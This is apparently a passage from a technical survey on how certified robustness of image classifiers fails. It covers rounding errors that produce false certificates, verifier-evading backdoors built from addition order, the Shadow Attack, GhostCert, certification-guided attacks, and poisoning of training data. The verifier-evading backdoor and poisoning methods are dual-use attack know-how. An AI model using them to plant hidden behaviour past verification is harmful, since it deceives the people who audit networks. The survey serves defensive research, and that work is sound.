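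Some of the remaining 4.79% could still come from rounding. Jin and colleagues acknowledge not studying how their success rate relates to smoothing's failure probability. Repeating the vote on each successful image, with enough fresh noise samples for a confidence bound, would settle the question. Until then, the 21.11% is not good evidence that rounding breaks smoothing for ordinary networks. The false certificates that Voráček and Hein constructed do not depend on the result of that test.

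### Verifiers that ignore rounding

Deterministic verifiers have no sampling error to confuse the result. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, Jia and Rinard (2020) attacked MIPVerify, a complete verifier, which should either prove robustness or produce a counterexample. MIPVerify turns the question into an optimisation problem and passes it to a commercial solver that uses floating-point arithmetic.

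They darkened a test image until MIPVerify only just certified it, then found the allowed change that brought the network closest to an error. They then randomly adjusted each pixel value by about two ten-millionths, trying to change the rounding errors enough to flip the network's answer. They tested 64 images on five implementations of the same layers in PyTorch, a standard machine learning library. The attack succeeded in 82 of the 320 cases.

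Winograd convolution, a fast method that rounds less accurately, accounted for 32 of the 82 successes, while the other four implementations had between 8 and 18 each. All five used the same weights, so whether an image had a known counterexample depended on which code ran the network.

Looser verifiers have some accidental protection against rounding error. CROWN, which uses bound propagation, certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the darkened ones, because its bounds were too loose to certify images so close to failure. Jia and Rinard could get a false certificate from it only by designing a network for the purpose. In that network, a neuron stays just below its activation threshold in exact arithmetic, but rounding sometimes pushes it over. Later layers can then multiply this tiny signal until it is as large as a normal class score.

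### Backdoors hidden by rounding

*Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues, 2021) describes a network in which one neuron's value depends on the order of addition. The neuron computes ω − ω + 1, where ω is at least 2⁵⁴. The network adds the 1 last and gets 1. The solver inside MIPVerify may add the 1 earlier, lose it to rounding and get 0, so the verifier treats the neuron as always off.

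They used this neuron to add a backdoor to an MNIST network. When the top-left pixel rises above 0.05, the network shifts its answer to the next digit. That pixel is black in every test image, so ordinary tests never trigger the backdoor. MIPVerify reported errors on 4.38% of images for changes of up to 0.1 per pixel, the same as for the original network. The correct figure was 100%, because an attacker could trigger the backdoor on every image within that limit.

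A weight of 2⁵⁴ would look suspicious, but a designer can spread it over many layers. Across 50 layers, the average weight is only about 2.1, and the trick still worked in nearly all trials.

Zombori and colleagues also found a defence against this backdoor. Changing every weight at random by up to one part in a billion left accuracy at 98.11% but stopped the two large terms from cancelling. About half the time, this disabled the backdoor permanently. When the backdoor stayed active, MIPVerify detected it on 98.3% of test images. They expect other numerical attacks would still work against this defence.

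A backdoor can also be triggered by the machine that runs the network. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) describes backdoors by Szász and colleagues that depend on the order of addition or the number of digits, with no special pattern in the input. The calculation 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 shows how this could work. A neuron that computes this sum is on if the machine adds the 1 last and off if it adds the 1 earlier. An inspector could test every input on one machine and never see the behaviour that appears on another. Even a verifier that models rounding correctly can miss such a backdoor if it assumes the wrong order or precision.

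### Ordinary networks and sabotaged ones

Murray tested how much this matters for Lipschitz certificates. The bounds in these certificates are usually loose, and Voráček and Hein had expected rounding errors in such networks to be very small. Murray used a certifier by Tobler and colleagues that has a computer-checked proof and calculates with exact fractions, so any violation had to come from rounding in the network.

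For three ordinary networks running in 32-bit arithmetic, Murray found violations only at ℓ2 radii between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002. A search at the standard radii (0.141 to 0.3) found none among the certified test images. In 16-bit arithmetic, violations occurred at radii up to about 0.009.

Murray then sabotaged the networks by adding a large constant to every neuron in the last hidden layer and cancelling it in the output layer. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing, and the Lipschitz bound stays the same. But 32-bit floating-point numbers near 1,000,000 are 0.0625 apart, so rounding removes the finer digits of the signal before the output layer cancels the constant.

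| Sabotaged network | Constant added | Certified test images proved non-robust |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,000,000 | 24 (0.25%) |
| Fashion MNIST | 3,000,000 | 204 (2.5%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,000,000 | 370 (7.9%) |

These are minimum counts, because the search may have missed some. The sabotaged MNIST network still classified 98.33% of test images correctly, compared with 98.40% before the sabotage, so an accuracy test would not expose the change. A user who trained the network has less reason to worry about rounding than a regulator who receives one from a company with something to gain.

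### Certifying the program as deployed

A certificate applies to a running system only if the proof covers the deployed program, including its rounding, or if someone has bounded how far that program can depart from the mathematical network. Murray takes the second approach. The usual Lipschitz check requires the gap between the top score and each rival to exceed L · ε, where L limits how fast that gap can change and ε is the radius. Murray's check requires

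gap > L · ε + E,

where E limits the effect of rounding on the gap at the original input and throughout the allowed ball. A larger L could not do this job, because rounding can change the scores by a fixed amount however close two inputs are.

The new check rejected every false certificate in Murray's experiments and certified nothing on the sabotaged networks at the standard radii. The table gives certified accuracy for the ordinary networks. The last column uses measurements from a more precise run of the network to tighten E.

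| Images | Rounding ignored | 32-bit rounding included | With measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 95.40% | 95.17% | 95.31% |
| Fashion MNIST | 79.54% | 78.47% | 79.08% |
| EMNIST, 62 classes | 75.37% | 74.54% | 75.01% |
| EMNIST, balanced | 71.25% | 68.33% | 70.06% |
| CIFAR-10 | 35.95% | 16.96% | 27.52% |

Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls by more than half without the measurements, which Murray attributes to the task rather than the size of the network. The loss disappears on all five if the network runs in 64-bit arithmetic, but in 16-bit arithmetic the method certifies nothing.

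An older verifier, GPUPoly, also accounts for rounding, but its 32-bit mode certified almost nothing on four of these five networks. Many other leading verifiers assume exact arithmetic throughout. Tsao and Talbot's *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* also describes a significant gap between the theory and its implementation.

Other researchers try to verify the deployed program itself. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) treats the network as a program, usually written in C, because the standard file formats for exchanging networks leave out details that affect rounding. This is closer to what runs, but Murray reports that the available tools solve few of the problems in the paper's benchmark, whose largest network has only 170,000 parameters.

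Jia and Rinard suggest designing the network so that rounding errors can't accumulate. If every layer's inputs are multiples of s₀ and every weight is a multiple of s₁, each exact weighted sum is a multiple of s₀s₁. As long as the computed sum's error is less than half of s₀s₁, rounding to the nearest multiple recovers the exact result on any machine.

Smoothing needs less than this, because once the noise is exact, rounding inside the base classifier doesn't invalidate the certificate. CERTIFY counts the votes of the program that ran, rounding included. But the deployed service has to use the same program. If an operator certifies a network on a graphics processor and then runs it on a phone that adds numbers in a different order, the phone has a different base classifier. The simplest remedy is to run CERTIFY again on the phone's version.

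The proofs behind Murray's guarantee are computer-checked, but the certifier that produced the results is a separate Python program without such a proof. The proofs also assume standard rounding rules, so they don't cover specialised chips or code that combines several operations and rounds differently.

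## Attacks outside the certified set, and certificates for wrong answers

Even if the noise, sampling and arithmetic are sound, a certificate covers only perturbations within its radius. Several attacks are designed to exceed that radius, and some produce a wrong answer with a larger certified radius than the correct answer had.

### What a certificate guarantees

Suppose a service receives an image z, and CERTIFY returns class c with radius R. This guarantees that g returns c for every input less than R away from z.

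A certified prediction of class c can still be wrong. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives the extreme case of a classifier that returns the same class for every input. No change to the input can alter its output, so its true radius is infinite everywhere, but with ten equally common classes it is right only 10% of the time.

The guarantee doesn't show that z is unaltered either. If an attacker made z by moving an original image x less than R, g gives both images the same class. If the attacker moved x further, the certificate for z doesn't cover x. The service never receives x, so it can't tell which happened. *Position* (2025), a paper arguing that certified robustness does not yet imply security, points out that a radius may measure the distance from a clean image to an adversarial one, from an adversarial image to a clean one, or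 between two adversarial images with different classes.

A valid certificate can cause an error. If the certified ball is large enough, an attacker may be able to turn a 3 into a 7 without leaving it, and the model will still classify the image as a 3. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) describes such an attack on MNIST that can reduce a certified model's true accuracy to random guessing. Certified accuracy is therefore a lower bound on robust accuracy only if the correct label stays the same throughout the ball. This assumption is safe for a photograph and a radius of 0.5, but not for large changes to a simple black-and-white digit.

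### The Shadow Attack

In *Breaking certified defenses*, Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) searched for altered images that look unaltered to a person but that the model misclassifies with a large certified radius. The change must be larger than the original image's certified radius, but a large change can be hard to see. For example, brightening every value of a 224 × 224 colour image by four levels out of 255 produces a change with an ℓ2 norm of about 6.1, twice the largest radius in the ImageNet results above.

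PGD limits the length of the change. The Shadow Attack drops that limit and subtracts three penalties from the attack's objective, maximising

L(x + δ) − λ_c · C(δ) − λ_tv · TV(δ) − λ_s · Dissim(δ),

where the λs set the weight of each penalty:

- C grows with the average size of the change in each colour channel, which stops the whole picture from becoming much lighter, darker or tinted.
- TV, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels of δ, so it penalises speckle.
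- Dissim measures how much the changes to red, green and blue differ. When it is small, pixels get lighter or darker but keep their hue.

The uniform brightening has a TV and a Dissim of zero. A checkerboard pattern that alternately adds and subtracts four levels has the same length, but its values at every pair of neighbouring pixels differ by eight levels, so its TV is very large.

A large certificate also requires the noisy copies to agree on the wrong class. Ghiasi and colleagues pick a wrong class and minimise its loss, averaged over 400 noisy copies, for 300 steps. Although averaging the losses is a poor way to take votes from the right class, it works well here because it concentrates on the copies that don't yet favour the chosen class, which a nearly unanimous vote also needs. The attack tries every wrong class and keeps the best result, except on ImageNet, where it tries only ten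 to save time.

The table gives the average certified radius for unaltered images and for attacked ones.

| Images | σ | Unaltered | Shadow Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.00 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| ImageNet | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.31 |
| ImageNet | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.38 |
| ImageNet | 1.00 | 1.04 | 0.64 |

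On CIFAR-10, the attacked images had larger radii on average than unaltered ones. On ImageNet this was true only at σ = 0.25, and barely, although Ghiasi and colleagues write that it held for the various models and noise levels. Trying more wrong classes might have raised the ImageNet figures. The attack found an adversarial example for every image on which the classifier didn't abstain, and a simpler version that applies the same pattern to all three colour channels succeeded on 98.5%. Networks trained with SmoothAdv were also vulnerable. At σ = 0.5 on CIFAR-10, their average radius was 0.60 for unaltered images and 0.65 for attacked ones.

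The same idea works against certificates that don't rely on noise or votes. CROWN-IBP trains networks that bound propagation can certify under an ℓ∞ limit, and its training loss is lower when the propagated ranges are narrow enough to rule out every other class. Ghiasi and colleagues combined that loss with the penalties in their attack to find images for which the ranges ruled out every class except a wrong one. The table gives averages over groups of published CIFAR-10 networks.

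| ℓ∞ limit | Networks | Unaltered images certified for the right class | Attacked images certified for a wrong class |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 9 small | 42.45% | 46.11% |
| 2/255 | 8 large | 46.10% | 50.23% |
| 8/255 | 9 small | 27.85% | 33.06% |
| 8/255 | 8 large | 28.83% | 32.68% |

In all four groups, the attacker got certificates for wrong answers more often than an honest user got them for right ones. (The paper's text gives the success rate at 2/255 as roughly 15%, which doesn't match its table.) The attack failed about one and a half times as often when it used the ordinary classification loss.

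### GhostCert

In the examples that Vo, Haq and colleagues (2026) show in *Certified but Fooled! Breaking Certified Defences with Ghost Certificates*, the Shadow Attack needed changes about 13 long. Their own attack, GhostCert, uses much shorter ones by changing only the parts of the picture that matter most to the classifier:

1. Divide the image into regions with the Segment Anything Model, a public network that outlines objects. Keep the regions larger than 300 pixels, and treat whatever is left over as one more region.
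2. Make a saliency map, S, which marks the pixels that most influence the classifier's answer.
3. Score each region M by Σ(M · S) / (ΣM + ΣS). A region scores well if it covers a lot of the saliency without being much larger than it needs to be. Keep the five best.
4. Run PGD on noisy copies of the image, changing pixels only inside those regions. After every step, rescale the change to the full permitted length.

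Because of the rescaling, the lengths in the results are the lengths that Vo and colleagues allowed. A shorter change might also have worked.

They attacked three smoothed classifiers on ImageNet: a single ResNet-50, an ensemble of three, and DensePure, which denoises each noisy copy many times before classifying it. For each defence and noise level, they took 100 images that the model classified correctly and certified, and allowed changes of length 2 to 10.

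On the ensemble at σ = 0.25, GhostCert's success rate was close to 100% when any wrong class counted as a success, while the Shadow Attack levelled off at about 40%. When the attacker had to get a certificate for one particular wrong class, GhostCert succeeded over 80% of the time and the Shadow Attack just over 20%. More noise made these targeted attacks harder. On DensePure at σ = 0.25, GhostCert succeeded on 30% to 100% of images, depending on the perturbation length allowed, compared with 30% to 65% for the Shadow Attack. GhostCert's wrong answers had certified radii similar to the Shadow Attack's or slightly smaller. Vo and colleagues still consider DensePure the most effective of the three defences.

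In the appendix to the extended version of the paper (2025), an untargeted attack counts as successful if the model no longer certifies the original class, so the figure of nearly 100% includes abstentions as well as false answers with certificates. Vo and colleagues counted abstentions separately in the targeted tests on the single ResNet-50, where 84% of attacks with a change of length 2 at σ = 0.5 made the model abstain. An abstention may be enough for an attacker who only wants to disrupt a service.

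Choosing the regions carefully also seems to matter less than one would expect from the method. In a small test on 20 images, with the ensemble at σ = 0.5 and changes of length 10, the untargeted attack succeeded 90% of the time with the chosen regions, 45% with five random regions, and 90% when it could change a random half of all the pixels. The chosen regions helped more in targeted attacks, which succeeded 30% of the time with them and 5% with random pixels, though 30% is only six images.

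Vo and colleagues tested how natural the images look by showing pairs of attacked images to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. The workers favoured GhostCert's image over the Shadow Attack's in 58% to 74% of choices. They were comparing two altered images, so this doesn't show that people would miss either change.

### Two certificates that don't conflict

One image in the GhostCert paper shows why none of this contradicts the smoothing theorem. The model classified the original correctly with a certified radius of 0.40. GhostCert moved the image by 4, which is outside that radius, and the model returned a wrong class with a certified radius of 1.23.

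A radius of 1.23 is the largest CERTIFY can return at σ = 0.5 with the 1,000 votes that Vo and colleagues used, so the vote for the wrong class was evidently unanimous. The change was probably hard to see, because a perturbation of length 4 spread evenly over a 224 × 224 colour image alters each value by about 2.6 levels out of 255, or by about 5.3 levels if it covers only a quarter of the image.

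The theorem would be wrong if some input had to belong to both classes. Every input within 0.40 of the original gets the right class, and every input within 1.23 of the altered image gets the wrong one. The two radii add up to 1.63 and the centres are 4 apart, so there is a gap of 2.37 between the balls. In general, valid certificates for different classes at x and z require

R(x) + R(z) ≤ ‖x − z‖.

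If GhostCert had produced the same two radii with a change of length 1.5, at least one of the certificates would have been false.

The proof's limit on how fast the score can change gives the same number. With σ = 0.5, the right class starts with a transformed score Φ⁻¹(p) of at least 0.40/0.5 = 0.8. For a unanimous vote against that class, the score has to fall to about −2.46, a drop of at least 3.26. The score can fall by at most 1/σ = 2 per unit of distance, so the attacker has to move the image by at least 1.63. GhostCert moved it about two and a half times as far.

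The theorem still holds, but a user who treats a large radius as a sign of a trustworthy answer would be misled. A system that accepted only answers with a radius of 1 or more would have rejected the original image and accepted the altered one. Adding more noise, within the usual range, wouldn't have solved the problem, because even at σ = 1.0 with 100,000 votes, the largest possible radius is 3.81, still short of 4.

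### Using radii to guide an attack

Certificates can also help an attacker search for adversarial examples. In *Et Tu Certifications*, Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2024) built an attack that uses them this way. While the image still has its original class, the attacker makes each step at least as long as the certified radius, since no shorter step can change the class. Once the image has a wrong class, the attacker can move it back towards the original by up to the certified radius at that point, and it will keep the wrong class.

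Suppose that the attacker moves along a straight line, and the original has a certified radius of 0.50. With a 10% margin, the first step is 0.55 long. If the image there still has its original class with a radius of 0.30, the next step is 0.33, which brings the total to 0.88. Say the radius is now 0.10, and the attack has a minimum step of 0.30. The attacker lands at 1.18 and finds a wrong class with a radius of 0.15. Every image within 0.15 of that point has the wrong class too, so the attacker can safely go back by 0.135, to 1.045. (The paper's formula for this last stage has the wrong sign and would move the image further away.)

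Cullen and colleagues call this the Certification Aware Attack (CAA). They counted an attack as successful only if the wrong answer also had a certificate. The table compares CAA with PGD attacks on the same smoothed classifiers. The excess is how far the change typically went beyond the original certified radius.

| Images | σ | Success, CAA | Success, PGD | Median length, CAA | Median length, PGD | Excess, CAA | Excess, PGD |
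|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.5 | 91% | 92% | 0.83 | 0.92 | 56% | 72% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 96% | 99% | 1.26 | 1.46 | 56% | 77% |
| ImageNet | 0.5 | 63% | 82% | 1.14 | 2.05 | 127% | 211% |
| ImageNet | 1.0 | 52% | 91% | 1.43 | 3.42 | 157% | 188% |

On CIFAR-10 the two attacks succeeded about equally often, and the CAA's changes were 10% to 14% shorter. The larger difference on ImageNet is harder to interpret because the medians cover only successful attacks, and the CAA failed on many more images, which may have been the ones that needed long changes. The CAA took about 5 seconds per image, compared with about 50 for the other attack.

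Each successful attack also sets an upper limit on the radius a better proof could certify. On CIFAR-10, the typical successful change was about 1.56 times the certified radius.

Cullen and colleagues recommend that a service keep certificates confidential and release only the predicted class. Withholding just the radius isn't enough, because anyone who knows σ can compute the radius from the class probabilities. Their attack still beat the others when they had to estimate σ.

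Hiding the certified radii makes attacks harder only for attackers who know little about the model. A white-box attacker, the usual assumption, has the weights and σ and can compute the radii by running CERTIFY on a private copy. Hiding the radii also leaves the model's true robust accuracy unchanged.

### The charge of false security

Cullen and colleagues argue that presenting certified models as robust to adversarial examples could give non-experts "a false sense of security". *Position* makes this criticism more broadly, arguing that a certificate does not show whether an input is clean or attacked. Nor does it measure the effort an attack would take, the paper argues, since attackers can use the certified radius as a guide.

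None of these attacks refuted a certificate, as Ghiasi, Vo, Cullen and their colleagues all say. The theorem rules out successful changes shorter than R, and their attacks succeed with longer ones.

The lower bound on accuracy also holds against any attacker who stays within the radius. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of their ImageNet test images at radius 0.5, and GhostCert's smallest perturbations were four times that size.

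The objection about effort is partly right, because a published radius can reduce the computing time an attack takes. But the certificate is a lower bound on the length of the change, not on computing time, and the CAA can approach that bound but not go below it.

The rules of a benchmark keep the attacker inside the certified radius, but nothing enforces that limit when people upload photographs to a website. There, a change of length 4 can be as easy to make and as hard to notice as one of length 0.5. The critics are right that a radius displayed next to an answer is poor evidence that the answer is correct. A developer who wants to claim more has to explain why real attackers would be limited to changes within the radius.

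### Certificates in the wrong norm

An attacker can leave the certified set with a change that looks no larger, by limiting a different measure of distance. Smoothing certifies ℓ2 distance, while many attacks limit ℓ∞ distance. If an image has d values and each changes by ε, the change has ℓ2 length ε√d. A certified ℓ2 radius of R therefore covers every ℓ∞ change up to R/√d.

| Images | Values | ℓ∞ change covered by an ℓ2 radius of 0.5 | ℓ2 radius needed to cover 8/255 | Smallest σ that allows this radius |
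|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 2.3/255 | 1.74 | 0.46 |
| ImageNet, 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 0.33/255 | 12.2 | 3.2 |

The last column assumes that all 100,000 votes agree. On ImageNet, the noise would need a standard deviation more than three times the full range from black to white, and no classifier could recognise much through it. If every value in an ImageNet image changes by the same amount, a radius of 0.5 covers a change of only a third of one brightness level, which is less than an ordinary image file can store.

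On small images, the conversion can still give good results. On CIFAR-10, an ℓ∞ limit of 2/255 requires an ℓ2 radius of only 0.43, so the 62.8% of images that Hedayatnia and colleagues certified at radius 0.5 are also certified at 2/255. The network trained for certification in *CTBENCH* reached 55.99%. At 8/255, smoothing does worse than certified training. Smoothing with σ = 1.0 certified only 7.32% of images at radius 1.75 in the tests by Sun and colleagues, while the large CROWN-IBP networks certified 28.83% on average.

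An ℓ∞ certificate also gives a weak ℓ2 guarantee. An ℓ2 attacker can concentrate the whole perturbation on one input value, so an ℓ∞ certificate of radius 8/255 guarantees an ℓ2 radius of only 8/255, or about 0.03.

### Why other noise doesn't solve the problem

Gaussian noise suits ℓ2 distance, Laplace noise suits ℓ1 distance (the sum of the sizes of all the changes), and researchers have found suitable noise for attacks that change only a few pixels. Two papers from 2020 proved that no noise works comparably well for ℓ∞.

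Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, consider any symmetric noise that is independent from one value to the next, with standard deviation σ. Their argument uses a base classifier that adds up all d values and compares the total with a threshold. Independent noise gives the total a standard deviation of only σ√d, because positive and negative errors partly cancel. An attacker who raises every value by ε moves the total by εd, with no cancelling. Measured in standard deviations of the noise, the attacker's shift is

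εd / (σ√d) = ε√d / σ,

which grows with the size of the image. Changing the shape of the noise doesn't help much, since the sum of many independent numbers is close to a bell curve anyway.

If p₁ and p₂ are the vote shares of the top two classes, with p₁ at least one half, the largest ℓ∞ radius that anyone can guarantee from them is at most

σ / (2√2 · √d) · ( 1/√(1 − p₁) + 1/√p₂ ).

For a 224 × 224 image with σ = 0.5 and vote shares of 99% and 1%, the limit on the certifiable ℓ∞ radius is about 2.3/255, whatever the shape of the noise distribution. Gaussian noise certifies 0.76/255, about a third of that. For a family of distributions that includes the Gaussian and Laplace, Kumar and colleagues prove a tighter limit, which puts Gaussian noise within a constant factor of the best when the vote is lopsided. Uniform noise is far worse, because its largest certifiable radius shrinks in proportion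 to 1/d and is less than 0.003/255 at the same σ.

*Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) also covers noise that is correlated between pixels. A certificate that holds for every base classifier requires the noisy copies to look much the same after any permitted change. Under an ℓ∞ limit of ε, the attacker has at least d/2 mutually perpendicular directions, each allowing a change of length ε√d. The noise must be large enough to hide a change in every one of them, and by Pythagoras' theorem the variances needed in each direction add up. For 99% of the pixels, the noise variance must therefore grow in proportion to d, and its standard deviation in proportion to √d.

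The constants in this second result are loose. To certify 8/255 on a 224 × 224 image whenever the top class leads by more than 50 percentage points, noise must have a typical standard deviation of at least 0.61 according to the theorem, while Gaussian noise needs about 18. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out noise that does much better than Gaussian at a particular image size. But the standard deviation of such noise would still have to grow with √d, which is why Blum and colleagues call Gaussian smoothing followed by division by √d almost optimal.

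Both limits apply to certificates that have to hold for every possible base classifier. Bound propagation avoids them because it examines the particular network.

### Poisoned training data

An attacker can also tamper with the training images before there is a network to certify. In *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?*, Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020) altered images from one class so that a network trained on them would have small certified radii for that class. They kept the correct labels and changed no CIFAR-10 pixel value by more than 0.03, or about eight brightness levels, so a person checking the data would see nothing odd.

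The attacker has to solve one optimisation problem inside another. In the inner problem, the victim trains a robust network on the clean and altered images together. In the outer problem, the attacker chooses the alterations that give this network the smallest possible average radius on the target class. Like SmoothAdv, the attack uses the network's averaged probabilities in place of votes.

They tested the attack on CIFAR-10 ships, averaging over five training runs. The last two columns give the share of ships that the smoothed classifier got right with a radius above zero. Misclassified images count as radius 0 in the averages.

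| Training method | σ | Average radius, clean | Average radius, poisoned | Certified, clean | Certified, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.06 | 85.8% | 26.8% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.22 | 75.0% | 42.3% |
| MACER | 0.25 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 83.8% | 72.4% |
| SmoothAdv | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.27 | 78.8% | 55.8% |

MACER trains the network to enlarge its certified radii directly. Poisoned data made for one training method also harmed networks trained with the others. Older poisoning attacks, designed against ordinary training, had hardly any effect on networks trained with noise. One of them cut an ordinary network's accuracy on the target class from 92.7% to 0.4%, but lowered a noise-trained network's accuracy only from 88.8% to 88.4%.

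None of the certificates became false, and the poisoned network was itself less robust. With σ = 0.25, the average change that PGD needed to fool the smoothed classifier on an image of a ship fell from 1.75 to 0.13.

The damage is therefore visible to anyone who certifies test images and looks at each class separately, provided the attacker hasn't touched those images. An average over all ten classes could hide much of it. If the other nine classes were unaffected, a fall from 0.52 to 0.06 for ships would lower the overall average by less than 0.05. Mehra and colleagues didn't try the attack on ImageNet, where the nested optimisation would take too much computation.
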